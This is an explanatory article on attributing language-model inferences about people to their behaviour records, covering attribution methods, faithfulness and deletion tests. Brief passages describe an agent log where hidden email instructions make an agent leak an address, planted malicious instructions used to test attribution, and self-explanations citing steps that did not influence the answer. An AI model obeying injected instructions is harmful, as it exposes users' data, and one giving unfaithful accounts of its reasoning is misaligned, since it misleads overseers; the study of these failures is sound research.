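# Explaining why a language model draws a particular inference about a person from their behaviour

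## What is a language model doing when it infers something about a person from their behaviour?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Shops, software companies and social scientists now give such models ordered lists of things a person did or said, called behavioural sequences, and ask what that person will do next, what they want, or what they are like. The model's answer, called a behavioural inference, may be a prediction (this person will buy a baby monitor) or a description (this person is expecting a child).

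A correct inference can still be hard to explain, because the model consists of billions of numbers and nobody wrote a rule into it that links cribs to pregnancies. Asking the model for its reasons produces more text, which may or may not describe what happened inside it. Explaining an inference means finding what produced it, whether in the record of the person's behaviour or elsewhere.

### How a record of behaviour becomes model input

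A language model takes tokens as input, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers and does all later computation on those lists. Before the model can infer anything from a behavioural sequence, someone has to write the sequence as tokens, which they can do in several ways.

Developers can represent a shopping history to a language model in several ways. *LLM Biases* (2026) defines a history as an ordered sequence H = (i₁, i₂, …, iₜ), where each i is the item that a person clicked, viewed or purchased at that step. *Tokenize Once, Recommend Anywhere* (2025) distinguishes three forms an item can take: a unique ID, a piece of text such as the title or description, or a short learned code. *On the Memorization Behavior of LLMs in Generative Recommendation* (2026) gives the example of an item with the code (6,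 102, 47). Developers add three new tokens to the model's vocabulary for it, one meaning "6 in first position", one "102 in second position" and one "47 in third position". An algorithm derives the code from the item's description, but the language model was not originally trained on these tokens, so developers often train it to connect them with ordinary words, for instance by making it produce the code from the title. The method in *Efficient Item ID Generation for Large-Scale LLM-based Recommendation* (2025) instead mixes ordinary text tokens with a single list of numbers for each item.

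This choice affects what an explanation has to cover. A model given the word "crib" can use whatever its training text contained about cribs, whereas a model given only an arbitrary ID has to rely on the purchase histories in which that ID appeared during training.

Other behavioural sequences are closer to ordinary prose. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote out a simulated traveller's choices among flights. One flight takes 10 hours 15 minutes with two stops and costs $100, another takes 4 hours 24 minutes without a stop and costs $750, and the traveller picks one without stating a preference. Conversations need no conversion. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of Amy, who asks ChatGPT for an honest opinion on part of her paper, receives a new draft, and replies that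 she would rather stick to refining because the draft is too pretentious.

Life events usually start as rows in a survey or register. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) turns each row of a long-running German household survey into a line of text. One line describes a job start at age 24 in 1972, with the details "Mechanical Engineers" and "Skilled worker". *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) instead represents Danish register data with an invented vocabulary of event tokens. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) also turns records into text, but from psychology experiments. A typical line in its data records that the participant pressed the key L and got 84.0 points.

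### Next-token prediction

Once the sequence has been converted into tokens, the model processes the numbers that represent them through many layers of arithmetic. Each layer combines information from different positions in the input, and the intermediate results are called the model's activations. The model then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the input and repeats the computation until the answer is complete.

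Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern this arithmetic. Qiu and colleagues explain that most current models first learn to predict upcoming words in a large collection of texts and are then trained further to follow instructions. Each training step compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to make that word more probable.

Recommending an item works the same way. For an item with a three-part code c₁, c₂, c₃ and a history H, the model computes

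P(c₁, c₂, c₃ | H) = P(c₁ | H) × P(c₂ | H, c₁) × P(c₃ | H, c₁, c₂),

and the software looks up which product the finished code belongs to. Nothing in this formula mentions the person's goals. A model might come to represent a goal internally because doing so improves its predictions, or it might do well enough from the fact that certain items tend to follow others. Training rewards either.

Developers often ask the model to state the person's goal explicitly. The prompt in *Generative Reasoning Recommendation via LLMs* (2025) tells the model to extract evidence from the purchase history, summarise the user's latent preferences and deduce an intent before naming the next item. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) uses a prompt that forbids merely listing products and asks for the "psychological drivers" behind them, written in the first person as if by the user.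 In *RAISE* (2026), the model must return three ranked hypotheses about a shopper's intent, each with a confidence value and the numbers of the steps in the record that support it. These instructions change what the model writes, but the step numbers are themselves predicted tokens, and a model can cite step 4 even if that step did not influence the hypothesis.

### A shopper with a crib, nappies and a gardening book

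In a hypothetical case, a shopper's history at an online store contains a crib, a pack of nappies and a gardening book. A language model reads the history, recommends a baby monitor, and adds that the shopper is expecting a child.

Surface features can be read directly from the record. In this history, they include the word "crib", the category "baby" on two of the three items, and the popularity of each product. In a record of key presses, a response that the participant keeps repeating would also be a surface feature. A latent need is a goal or motive that the record does not state but that would explain the behaviour in it. Here it could be getting a home ready for a newborn, buying a present for a sister, or fitting out a room for a visiting grandchild. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a test of how well models understand shopping sessions, defines intention as an internal mental state that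 affects decisions, so no log of purchases contains it.

### Three places the evidence can come from

Information about the shopper can reach the model's answer by three routes. The most obvious is the current input, which contains the shopper's history and any instructions. Older recommenders often compress this history into a fixed list of numbers before scoring any product. The system in *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) keeps the history in the prompt while the model generates its recommendation, so the individual purchases stay available at every step.

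The second route is an external memory store, which holds memory entries, stored items about a person or a past episode that the system can retrieve and place in the model's input. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built one for each user in *IntPro*. Their motivating example is a reader who highlights a technical term and might want a definition, a comparison with related terms or the history of the concept. The highlight alone does not show which, but the reader's past behaviour might. The model decides whether to consult the store. If it does, a search procedure ranks the entries by similarity to the model's guesses about the reader's intent. A retrieved entry becomes input text like any other, but an explanation of the inference also has to cover why that entry was retrieved and others were not.

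The rest comes from the trained weights, which mostly hold regularities across many people, learned from general text and from any behavioural data used in later training. Some developers also adjust the weights to an individual user, and those weights then hold information about that person too.

When a language model has little information about a person, it can fall back on a stereotype learned in training. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to show how this happens. Suppose that of every 100 shoppers who buy a crib and nappies, 80 are expecting a child and 20 are buying for someone else (the figures are made up). The odds that a shopper is expecting are then 4 to 1. If the record also includes a gardening book, and such books are equally common in both groups, the odds don't change. A model that has learned these frequencies will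 tell all 100 shoppers that they are expecting, and it will be right about 80 of them without having used anything that distinguishes one from another. Now suppose the record also includes a gift-wrapping order, and such orders are twenty times as common among people buying for others. The odds fall to 4 to 20, a probability of about 17%. More information about a person can therefore outweigh the group average, provided that the model weights it correctly.

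Language models do not reliably base their inferences about a person on that person's behaviour. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without specific training often fall back on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. Some tasks make such assumptions hard to avoid. *PAARS* (2025), a system that simulates shoppers, has a language model read a real customer's searches, views and purchases and produce an age range, a marital status and an income. A shopping log rarely contains these details, so the model has to rely on what it associates with people who buy such things.

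It can also be impossible to tell from the output which part of the training an association came from. The LifeSentence model, a 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral Small 3.1 with extra training on the German survey, reconstructs people's incomes from their life events, age and gender. Its estimates for women drop when a child is born, while those for men keep rising. The model trained on real incomes from the survey, so the pattern may come from those. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that it may equally reflect stereotypes in the text on which Mistral first trained.

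### Four questions about one recommendation

"Why did the model say that?" covers at least four different questions in the shopper's case.

- Which items in the history mattered? An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input or memory contributed to an output. One would expect a high score for the crib and a low one for the gardening book.
- Which memories mattered? The store may have kept an entry from an earlier chat in which the shopper asked about prams, and that entry may have done more than the crib.
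- What did the model represent? Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple classifier or regressor that they train to read a quantity, such as "expecting a child", from the model's activations. The result needs comparing with a floor: how well one could predict the same quantity from simple surface features without the activations.
- Did the model infer a need, or did it match the category "baby"?

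Answering one of these questions leaves the others largely open. High attributions for the crib and the nappies are equally consistent with a model that inferred a pregnancy and one that matched two "baby" items to a third. A probe might find "expecting a child" in a model's activations even if the model didn't use it to make the recommendation.

Telling these possibilities apart usually requires a counterfactual test, in which one changes a single thing in the input, the memory or the activations and checks whether the output changes. One could replace the crib and nappies with a book on pregnancy and a course of antenatal classes, neither of which the store files under "baby". If the model then stops recommending the monitor, category matching looks more likely, though the model might also be bad at recognising pregnancy from the new purchases. Sometimes no available test separates the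 candidates. The shopper's motive, for instance, is not identifiable from three purchases, meaning that they don't narrow it to a single possibility.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the store prints "because you are preparing for a new baby" under the recommendation. Most people would find this reason convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the process behind the model's output. An explanation can be one without being the other. Their example is a text generator that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. It gets better at writing convincing explanations, but nothing in its training makes them reflect what the model did. If the recommending model writes the reason itself, the reason is a self-explanation, which is a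 model's own statement, before or after its answer, of why it gave that answer. A self-explanation also needs to be checked for faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning, because anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. They reject comparing the explanation with the reasons people consider correct, since a model can be wrong, or right for odd reasons, and a good explanation should reveal that. They also reject testing whether explanations help users make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, although every highlight misdescribes the model's reasoning.

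We can still treat an explanation as a claim and test it against the model. An attribution map scores how much each part of the input mattered. To test it, we can erase the highest-scoring parts and see whether the output changes, then erase the lowest-scoring parts and see whether it stays the same. Such maps rest on the assumption that the parts contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. The shopper's history could easily violate this assumption. If the crib and the nappies would each trigger the monitor alone, erasing just one of them changes nothing, and a careless reader would conclude that neither mattered.

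They also argue against judging whether a method is faithful with a yes or no. Any explanation simplifies the computation it describes, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the explanation and the computation differ. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. That seems the sensible standard for behavioural inferences too, since a method might do well on long purchase histories and badly on histories of three items.

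### Explaining the person and explaining the model

Much of the work on behavioural inference uses the word "explanation" in a different sense. In Liu and colleagues' IntPro system, an "intent explanation" consists of a quotation of what the user did, the goal it served, and the reason some cue in the situation points to that goal. For the entries in the memory store, a second language model writes these explanations after seeing the correct label, so they may be good accounts of the user but cannot be accounts of how a model arrived at the label.

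The same holds for the "insights" in *Behavior Latticing*, which Zhao and colleagues define as inferences about a user's underlying motivations. They rate each insight for accuracy, meaning whether it is true of the user, and for depth, meaning whether it goes beyond restating what the user did. On a scale from −3 to 3, their method averaged 1.17 for depth and 1.30 for accuracy, while an earlier system averaged −0.37 and 1.72. These ratings assess claims about Amy and people like her. The model also lists the observations that support each insight, but that list is another claim by the model that would need testing.

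An explanation can be right about the person but wrong about the model, or the other way round. The shopper may be pregnant, but if the system recommended the monitor only because crib buyers tend to buy monitors, then "because you are preparing for a new baby" is not the reason it was recommended. In another case, the model may have inferred a pregnancy and based its recommendation on it, while the shopper was buying for a sister. The printed reason is then an accurate account of the model, but the shopper isn't pregnant. Asking the shopper would reveal the mistake about the pregnancy, but only an experiment on the model can reveal a mistake about why it recommended the monitor.

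## Which items in the history drove the prediction?

The shopper's history contains a crib, a pack of nappies and a gardening book, and the model recommends a baby monitor. To find out which items mattered, one can delete some of them, rerun the model and check the monitor's new probability. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the monitor has a probability of 0.8 if the history contains the crib, the nappies or both, and 0.2 if it contains neither, and that the gardening book makes no difference. Let v(S) be the probability of the monitor when the history contains only the items in the set S.

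An attribution method turns probabilities like these into one score per item. The scores depend on which output the investigator picks. The crib could affect the probability of the words "baby monitor" more or less than it affects the probability of the sentence "the shopper is expecting a child". *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes that tests of attributions change only the inputs that can receive a score and measure the same output the scores are meant to explain.

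### Deleting one item at a time

Leave-one-out scores each item by how far the probability falls when that item alone is missing:

LOO(i) = v(all items) − v(all items except i).

A history of d items takes d + 1 runs of the model, one for the full history and one for each deletion. In the example, deleting either the crib or the nappies leaves the other in the history, so the probability stays at 0.8. The gardening book has no effect on the prediction, so all three items score 0.

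The zeros are correct, but each means only that deleting that one purchase would not change the probability of the monitor. Deleting the crib and the nappies together lowers the probability to 0.2.

### Sharing the credit between items

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the items to an empty history one at a time and noting how much each one raises the probability when it arrives. An item's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of arrival:

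φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of items that leaves out i. The order of arrival is only a device for averaging. The items present in each run keep their original order in the record.

Three items can be added in six orders. In three, the crib comes before the nappies and raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, a contribution of 0.6. In the other three, the nappies come first and the crib adds nothing. The crib's score is the average over all six orders, 0.3. By the same reasoning, the nappies also get 0.3 and the book gets 0. The scores add up to 0.6, the difference between the probability with the full history and the probability with an empty one.

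A score of 0.3 is a share of the credit, and it doesn't correspond to any deletion one could make. Deleting the crib from this model's input lowers the probability by either 0 or 0.6, depending on whether the nappies are present. Models that use the two items quite differently can also end up with the same shares:

| How the model uses the crib and the nappies | Neither present | One present | Both present | Shapley value of the crib | Leave-one-out score of the crib |
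|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Each adds the same amount | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| It needs both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Neither kind of score shows that the model inferred a need. Both depend only on v, so a model that infers a pregnancy and one that matches the category "baby" will get identical scores if they give the monitor the same probabilities. Telling them apart requires a history for which they would give the monitor different probabilities.

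Calculating exact Shapley values requires the probability for every subset of the history, so a history of d items takes 2ᵈ runs, which is 8 for three items and 1,048,576 for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies the method to documents that a search system places in a model's input, and notes that the computation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. For longer inputs, investigators estimate the values from a sample of subsets, most often with Kernel SHAP.

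### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one nudges an input number. It only describes the immediate surroundings of the actual input. Integrated gradients average it along a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a blank input, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

To apply this to the shopper, let c and n be the amounts of crib and nappies, each between 0 and 1, and let f = 0.2 + 0.6(c + n − cn). This gives the right probability for all four combinations of each item being present or absent. When both items are fully present, the gradient for the crib is 0.6(1 − n) = 0, which matches leave-one-out. Along the line c = n = α from no items to both, the gradient is 0.6(1 − α), and its average is 0.3, which matches Shapley.

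Software approximates the integral with a sum. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 20 steps, each requiring a forward run of the model and a backward run to compute the gradients. The number of steps doesn't have to grow with the number of items, but the investigator needs access to the model's weights. In a language model, the line runs through the lists of numbers that represent tokens, and most points on it don't correspond to any token. The choice of baseline also changes the scores.

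### A linear model fitted to random deletions

One can delete items at random and fit a simple model to the results. Unlike leave-one-out, this can delete several items together, and unlike exact Shapley values, it doesn't require every combination. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) did this for language models in four steps.

1. Split the input into sources, such as sentences. For a shopping history, each purchase could be a source.
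2. Create random versions of the input, keeping each source with probability 1/2.
3. For each version, compute the probability p that the model gives its original answer, and convert it to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear model g = b + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, where zᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is the attribution score.

Lasso, the fitting procedure, sets most of the weights to exactly zero. This suits the task because an answer usually depends on only a handful of sources, and it keeps the number of runs small. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. In theory, the number of runs needed grows with k log d, where k is the number of sources that matter and d is the total number of sources. Attributing an answer this way takes about 32 times as much computation as generating it, though the runs can happen in parallel and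 can be reused for any other statement in the same answer.

For the shopper, if we ignore the Lasso penalty and use every possible deletion equally often, the crib and the nappies each get a weight of ln 4, about 1.39, and the book gets 0. Converted back to probabilities, the fitted model's predictions are 0.33 with neither baby item, 0.67 with one and 0.89 with both, while the true figures are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. The predictions are wrong because a linear model cannot represent the fact that either baby item alone is enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many sources contain the same information, and suggest setting aside a few deletions to check whether the fitted model predicts their effects.

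ContextCite was tested on question answering and news summaries, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets and two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. None of the data were records of a person's behaviour. With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights and gradients. It also beat Kernel SHAP, which fits a similar linear model but gives far more weight to deletions that remove almost everything or almost nothing.

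Another weakness of ContextCite matters more for behavioural inferences. It scores the sources of a statement given everything the model has already written. If a model writes "he was born in 1990" and then "he is 34 years old", the second statement may get no source, because the first already contains the information. The same problem will often arise when a recommender's prompt asks it to state the shopper's intent before naming a product. Once the model has written that the shopper is expecting a child, the crib in the shopper's history may score close to zero as a source for recommending a baby monitor, even if the model needed the crib to infer that the shopper was expecting.

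### Attention weights

Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer contains several attention heads. When the model processes a token, each head gives the tokens up to that point weights that sum to one, and combines information from them in those proportions. The model computes these weights while answering, so reading them takes no extra runs. But a large weight on "crib" just before the model wrote "baby monitor" isn't enough to show that the crib was the reason.

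In 2019, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly on the basis of small text classifiers. Jain and Wallace found in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and could often be changed substantially without much effect on the output (recounted in Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, 2025). Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model learns its attention weights together with all its other weights. Finding different attention weights that give the same output therefore doesn't prove that the original ones explain nothing.

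Later experiments found that how well attention explains a prediction depends on the model. In the ContextCite tests, attention averaged over all heads did nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B and quite badly for Phi-3-mini. One likely reason is that heads have different functions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head put most of its weight on the three distances in the text, while two others put theirs on unrelated words.

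Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each attention head. The score of a source is Σ θₕ × (attention that head h pays to the source), and training sets the coefficients θₕ so that the scores predict the effects of random deletions. Training takes 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or 64,000 runs. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run. On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2 did about as well as fitting a new linear model for every answer. It can also attribute an answer to the model's own intermediate reasoning. With the recommender that states an intent first, one could trace the monitor to the stated intent, and the stated intent to the purchases.

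Other successors reduce the computation in different ways. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out by scoring groups of sources before individual ones and by using a smaller model in place of the large one, which is faster but less accurate. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores sentences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and needs neither gradients nor a fitted model. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) fits a surrogate to models whose internals the investigator cannot access.

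| Method | Runs for a history of d items | Needs the model's internals | Score of the crib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | d + 1 | No | 0 |
| Shapley values, exact | 2ᵈ | No | 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients | About 20, each forward and backward | Yes | 0.3 |
| ContextCite | About 32 | No | 1.39, in log-odds |
| Averaged attention | None beyond the original | Yes | Not fixed by v |
| AT2 | 64,000 once, then less than one per answer | Yes | Not fixed by v |

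These costs add up when every run is a paid call to a large model. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared methods for explaining how models decide whether two database records describe the same thing. Methods that alter the input and rerun the model gave more trustworthy explanations, but at a cost they call prohibitive. They propose a compromise, Ellmer, which first asks the model which features mattered and uses the reply to choose which alterations to try. Ellmer's explanations were of similar quality for as little as a tenth of the cost.

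### Redundant purchases

Behavioural sequences tend to repeat. An expectant parent buys nappies, then wipes, then more nappies, and any one of these might be enough for the model to recommend the monitor. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how such repetition affects attribution in documents. They gave four models six-page inputs in which a fact appeared more than once, such as in a chart and a sentence. When they covered only the place that a benchmark listed as the source, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they had found, 20–53% did. So 41–56% of the answers depended on the fact but stayed correct when only the listed place was covered. Each percentage is based on only 25 to 32 answers, from inputs that the researchers had selected to contain copies.

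They also ran ContextCite on one of the models, Qwen3-4B. Without copies, the block of text containing the fact ranked between second and third on average. With copies, it fell to thirteenth and its score dropped to about a third of what it had been. The combined score of all the copies was about the same as the score of the single block without repetition, so ContextCite divided the credit among them, much as Shapley values divide 0.6 between the crib and the nappies.

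The obvious remedy is to delete redundant items as a group. Deleting the crib and the nappies together gives a drop of 0.6, which is the effect of all the baby-related evidence. Someone still has to decide which items to group. Yuan and colleagues had a model look for copies and confirm each one, and covering the confirmed copies closed 78% of the gap between covering one place and covering them all. A cruder rule, covering every block with a matching phrase or number, removed the answer at least as often but covered three times the area.

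Deleting the group still doesn't reveal which member the model used. If the history contains both the crib and the nappies, and either would be enough to support the inference, the outputs after deleting one or both will be the same whichever item the model relied on.

### Order and recency

Deleting an item can also change the positions of the others. Suppose the shopper bought the gardening book last and the model gives extra weight to the latest purchase. Deleting the book makes the nappies the latest purchase, so the probability of the monitor may rise. Leave-one-out would then give the book a negative score that has little to do with gardening. AT2 avoids part of this problem by leaving the item's tokens in place and stopping every attention head from attending to them.

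To measure the effect of order itself, one can keep all the items and shuffle them:

order effect = v(actual order) − average of v over shuffled orders.

Each shuffle requires one run of the model. Scores based only on whether an item is present cannot measure the effect of order, because every shuffled history contains the same items.

### Histories that no person would have

Some deletions leave a record that makes no sense. If the shopper bought a crib and later returned it, deleting the purchase leaves a return of something they never bought. In a life-event record, deleting the start of a job leaves a promotion without a job. Text has the same problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a passage in which one sentence mentions John, the next mentions Charlie, and a third begins with "He". Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John.

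A model's reaction to an altered record unlike those it was trained on may be a poor guide to how it handles real ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires that the scores predict the effects of the alterations and that the model's training covered inputs altered in that way. Deleting the gardening book probably meets the second condition, because plenty of people buy a crib and nappies without a gardening book, but deleting only one entry from a purchase and its return probably doesn't.

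How words are removed also affects the result. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares deleting words with replacing them with a mask symbol in a 0.8-billion-parameter model. On one task, deleting the words that Kernel SHAP ranked highest lowered the probability of the answer by 0.658 on average, while masking the same words lowered it by 0.584.

Another option is substitution. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method called ReAgent, which replaces each token with plausible alternatives and measures the change in the output. Replacing the crib with a bookcase would leave a believable history. But a bookcase carries its own information, perhaps that the shopper has just moved house, so the score would compare the crib with a bookcase rather than with no item. Researchers can also choose replacements to test whether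 a model relies on shortcuts.

### Tracing an agent's action to earlier steps

A language-model agent carries out a task over many steps, in which it might call software tools, read the results and consult stored memories. The log of those steps can be long, and the action to be explained comes at the end. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, split the log into components C₁, C₂, and so on, one for each observation or action, and show them to the model one by one. A component's score is the rise in the log-probability of the final action a when that component appears:

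gᵢ = ln p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − ln p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁).

This takes one run per component. They then score each sentence s in the highest-scoring components by adding two quantities. "Drop" is how far the action's log-probability falls when s is removed. "Hold" is the action's log-probability given s alone, minus its log-probability given the log up to and including the component containing s.

For the shopper's purchases in the order crib, nappies, book, the first formula gives the crib ln 0.8 − ln 0.2, about 1.39, and the nappies 0. If the nappies had come first, they would have received all the credit. Drop and Hold don't have this bias towards earlier items. Their scores sum to 0 for the crib, 0 for the nappies and −1.39 for the book, which separates the book from the other two. Leave-one-out could not do this.

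The researchers tried the method on eight logs they had constructed with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one, the agent is a family financial adviser told to discourage expensive purchases. The user ignores its advice, buys a costly gaming laptop and reports that it has helped them earn $800. The agent then recommends a $1,000 chair. The user's report scored higher than any other step, and the sentence about the $800 ranked first within it. In another log, an email contains hidden instructions that make the agent leak an address, and the method picked out both the email and the sentence with the instructions.

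To compare the methods, the researchers had five annotators mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and kept those that all five marked. Drop and Hold's top-scoring sentence was among these in 94% of cases, compared with 81% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. With only eight logs, that gap is equivalent to one log. Agreement with annotators also measures only how plausible the attributions are. The preprint's deletion scores are better evidence of faithfulness because they come from the model itself.

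### Testing an attribution by deletion

Deletion tests check a ranking of items against the model's behaviour. Let a be the model's answer and x the full input, and let K be a set of cut-offs, such as the top one, two or three items. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines the two standard measures as follows:

comprehensiveness = average over k in K of [ ln p(a | x) − ln p(a | x without the top k items) ]

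sufficiency = average over k in K of [ ln p(a | x) − ln p(a | only the top k items) ].

A good ranking should score high on comprehensiveness, because removing the top items makes the answer much less likely, and low on sufficiency, because keeping only those items leaves the answer nearly as likely as before. ContextCite's main measure, the top-k drop, is comprehensiveness calculated at a single cut-off.

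For the shopper, with cut-offs of one and two items, the ranking (crib, nappies, book) has a comprehensiveness of (0 + 1.39) / 2, about 0.69, and a sufficiency of 0, the ideal value. The ranking (crib, book, nappies) has the same sufficiency but a comprehensiveness of 0. Placing a redundant item last lowers comprehensiveness but doesn't worsen sufficiency. Leave-one-out gives all three items the same score, so its result would depend on how the software breaks ties.

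The two measures also rank real methods differently. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that its own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average result on a comprehensiveness-type test with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but not on a sufficiency-type test. Methods that concentrate their scores on a few tokens, including integrated gradients and attention, sometimes did better on the sufficiency-type test. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* finds that, on the 0.8-billion-parameter model, methods that delete several words together beat leave-one-out on both measures across 100 test cases.

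The choice of cut-offs matters for long inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the top 1% to 5% of tokens for long texts, partly to limit the number of runs, while *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10% to 50%, so their scores are not comparable. In a history of 200 purchases, the top 1% is only two purchases. If the shopper bought nappies ten times, the model will probably give the same answer after those two are removed, however good the ranking is.

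An answer can also stay the same after a deletion because the model would have given it anyway. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* finds that deleting important sentences has a limited effect for every method tested, because models can write plausible text from what they learned in training. Similarly, the prediction about the shopper still has a probability of 0.2 after both baby items are deleted.

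*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a common test that checks whether the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output. Shapley values pass this test by construction, so passing it doesn't show whether they describe the model well. A harder test is to plant a cause and see whether the method finds it. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted malicious instructions that changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked the inserted text first more than 95% of the time, though a planted command is a much stronger influence than most purchases.

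### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a large class of attribution methods, defined by two properties, cannot reliably answer some basic questions about a model.

- **Completeness:** the scores of all features add up to f(x) minus the average output on the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score is the one it would get if its own function were the whole model.

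Shapley values, in the form used by SHAP software, and integrated gradients have both properties. Leave-one-out doesn't have both, since its scores for the shopper add up to 0 and completeness would require 0.6.

A model with a single feature is enough to show the problem. Let x be the amount the shopper spends on baby products, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and this shopper is at 1. Consider two possible models for the probability of recommending the monitor:

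f(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x

g(x) = 0.2 + 1.8x − 1.2x².

Both models give 0.2 at the baseline and 0.8 for this shopper. With only one feature, completeness fixes its score at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for both. Yet at x = 1 the slope is +0.6 for f and −0.6 for g. If the shopper spent 10% more, f would rise to 0.86, but g would fall to about 0.73, perhaps because very heavy spending suggests someone buying for a nursery. An investigator who reads the positive score as "more spending would make the monitor more likely" is right about f but wrong about g, and can't tell from the score which model they have.

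The general theorem concerns someone who uses an attribution to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near an input. Specificity is the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst-case model. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for reading its scores,

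specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss gets 0.5 for both, so no rule can beat it in the worst case. The proof changes the function at points away from the input. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes the bent functions, which is true of neural networks of moderate size. If the investigator already knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply and these methods give the right answer.

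The result describes the worst case, so models trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with small networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. The experiments did not include language models.

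For behavioural sequences, the theorem applies most directly to quantities such as prices, amounts and the number of days since a purchase. An item that is either present or absent has only two values, too few for the theorem, but a Shapley value can still leave the same kind of question unanswered for such an item. In the earlier table, the crib scored 0.3 in all three models, while deleting it lowered the probability by 0, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on the model.

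One can still find out whether the output responds to a feature by querying the model directly, changing the feature many times and checking the output. If the output cannot change faster than some known rate L, then n random queries within a distance δ of the input will detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ, and will never report an effect that doesn't exist. This can take many runs. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features that needs about 20,000 runs to reach a detection rate above 90%.

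Questions about a shopping history often take much less computation to answer. It takes two runs to find out whether the model would still recommend the monitor without the crib, and a third to see what happens without either baby item. Testing every combination of the shopper's three purchases takes eight runs. With twenty purchases, it would take more than a million, so the investigator has to choose beforehand which deletions to try.

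## Which stored memories drove the prediction?

Deleting a purchase from the input and rerunning the model shows whether the prediction depended on it. The same test works for a memory entry, but software wrote that entry, perhaps months ago, may have rewritten it since, and then selected it from hundreds of others. Explaining the prediction therefore requires finding out both whether the entry affected the answer and how it reached the input in that form.

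### The stages of a memory system

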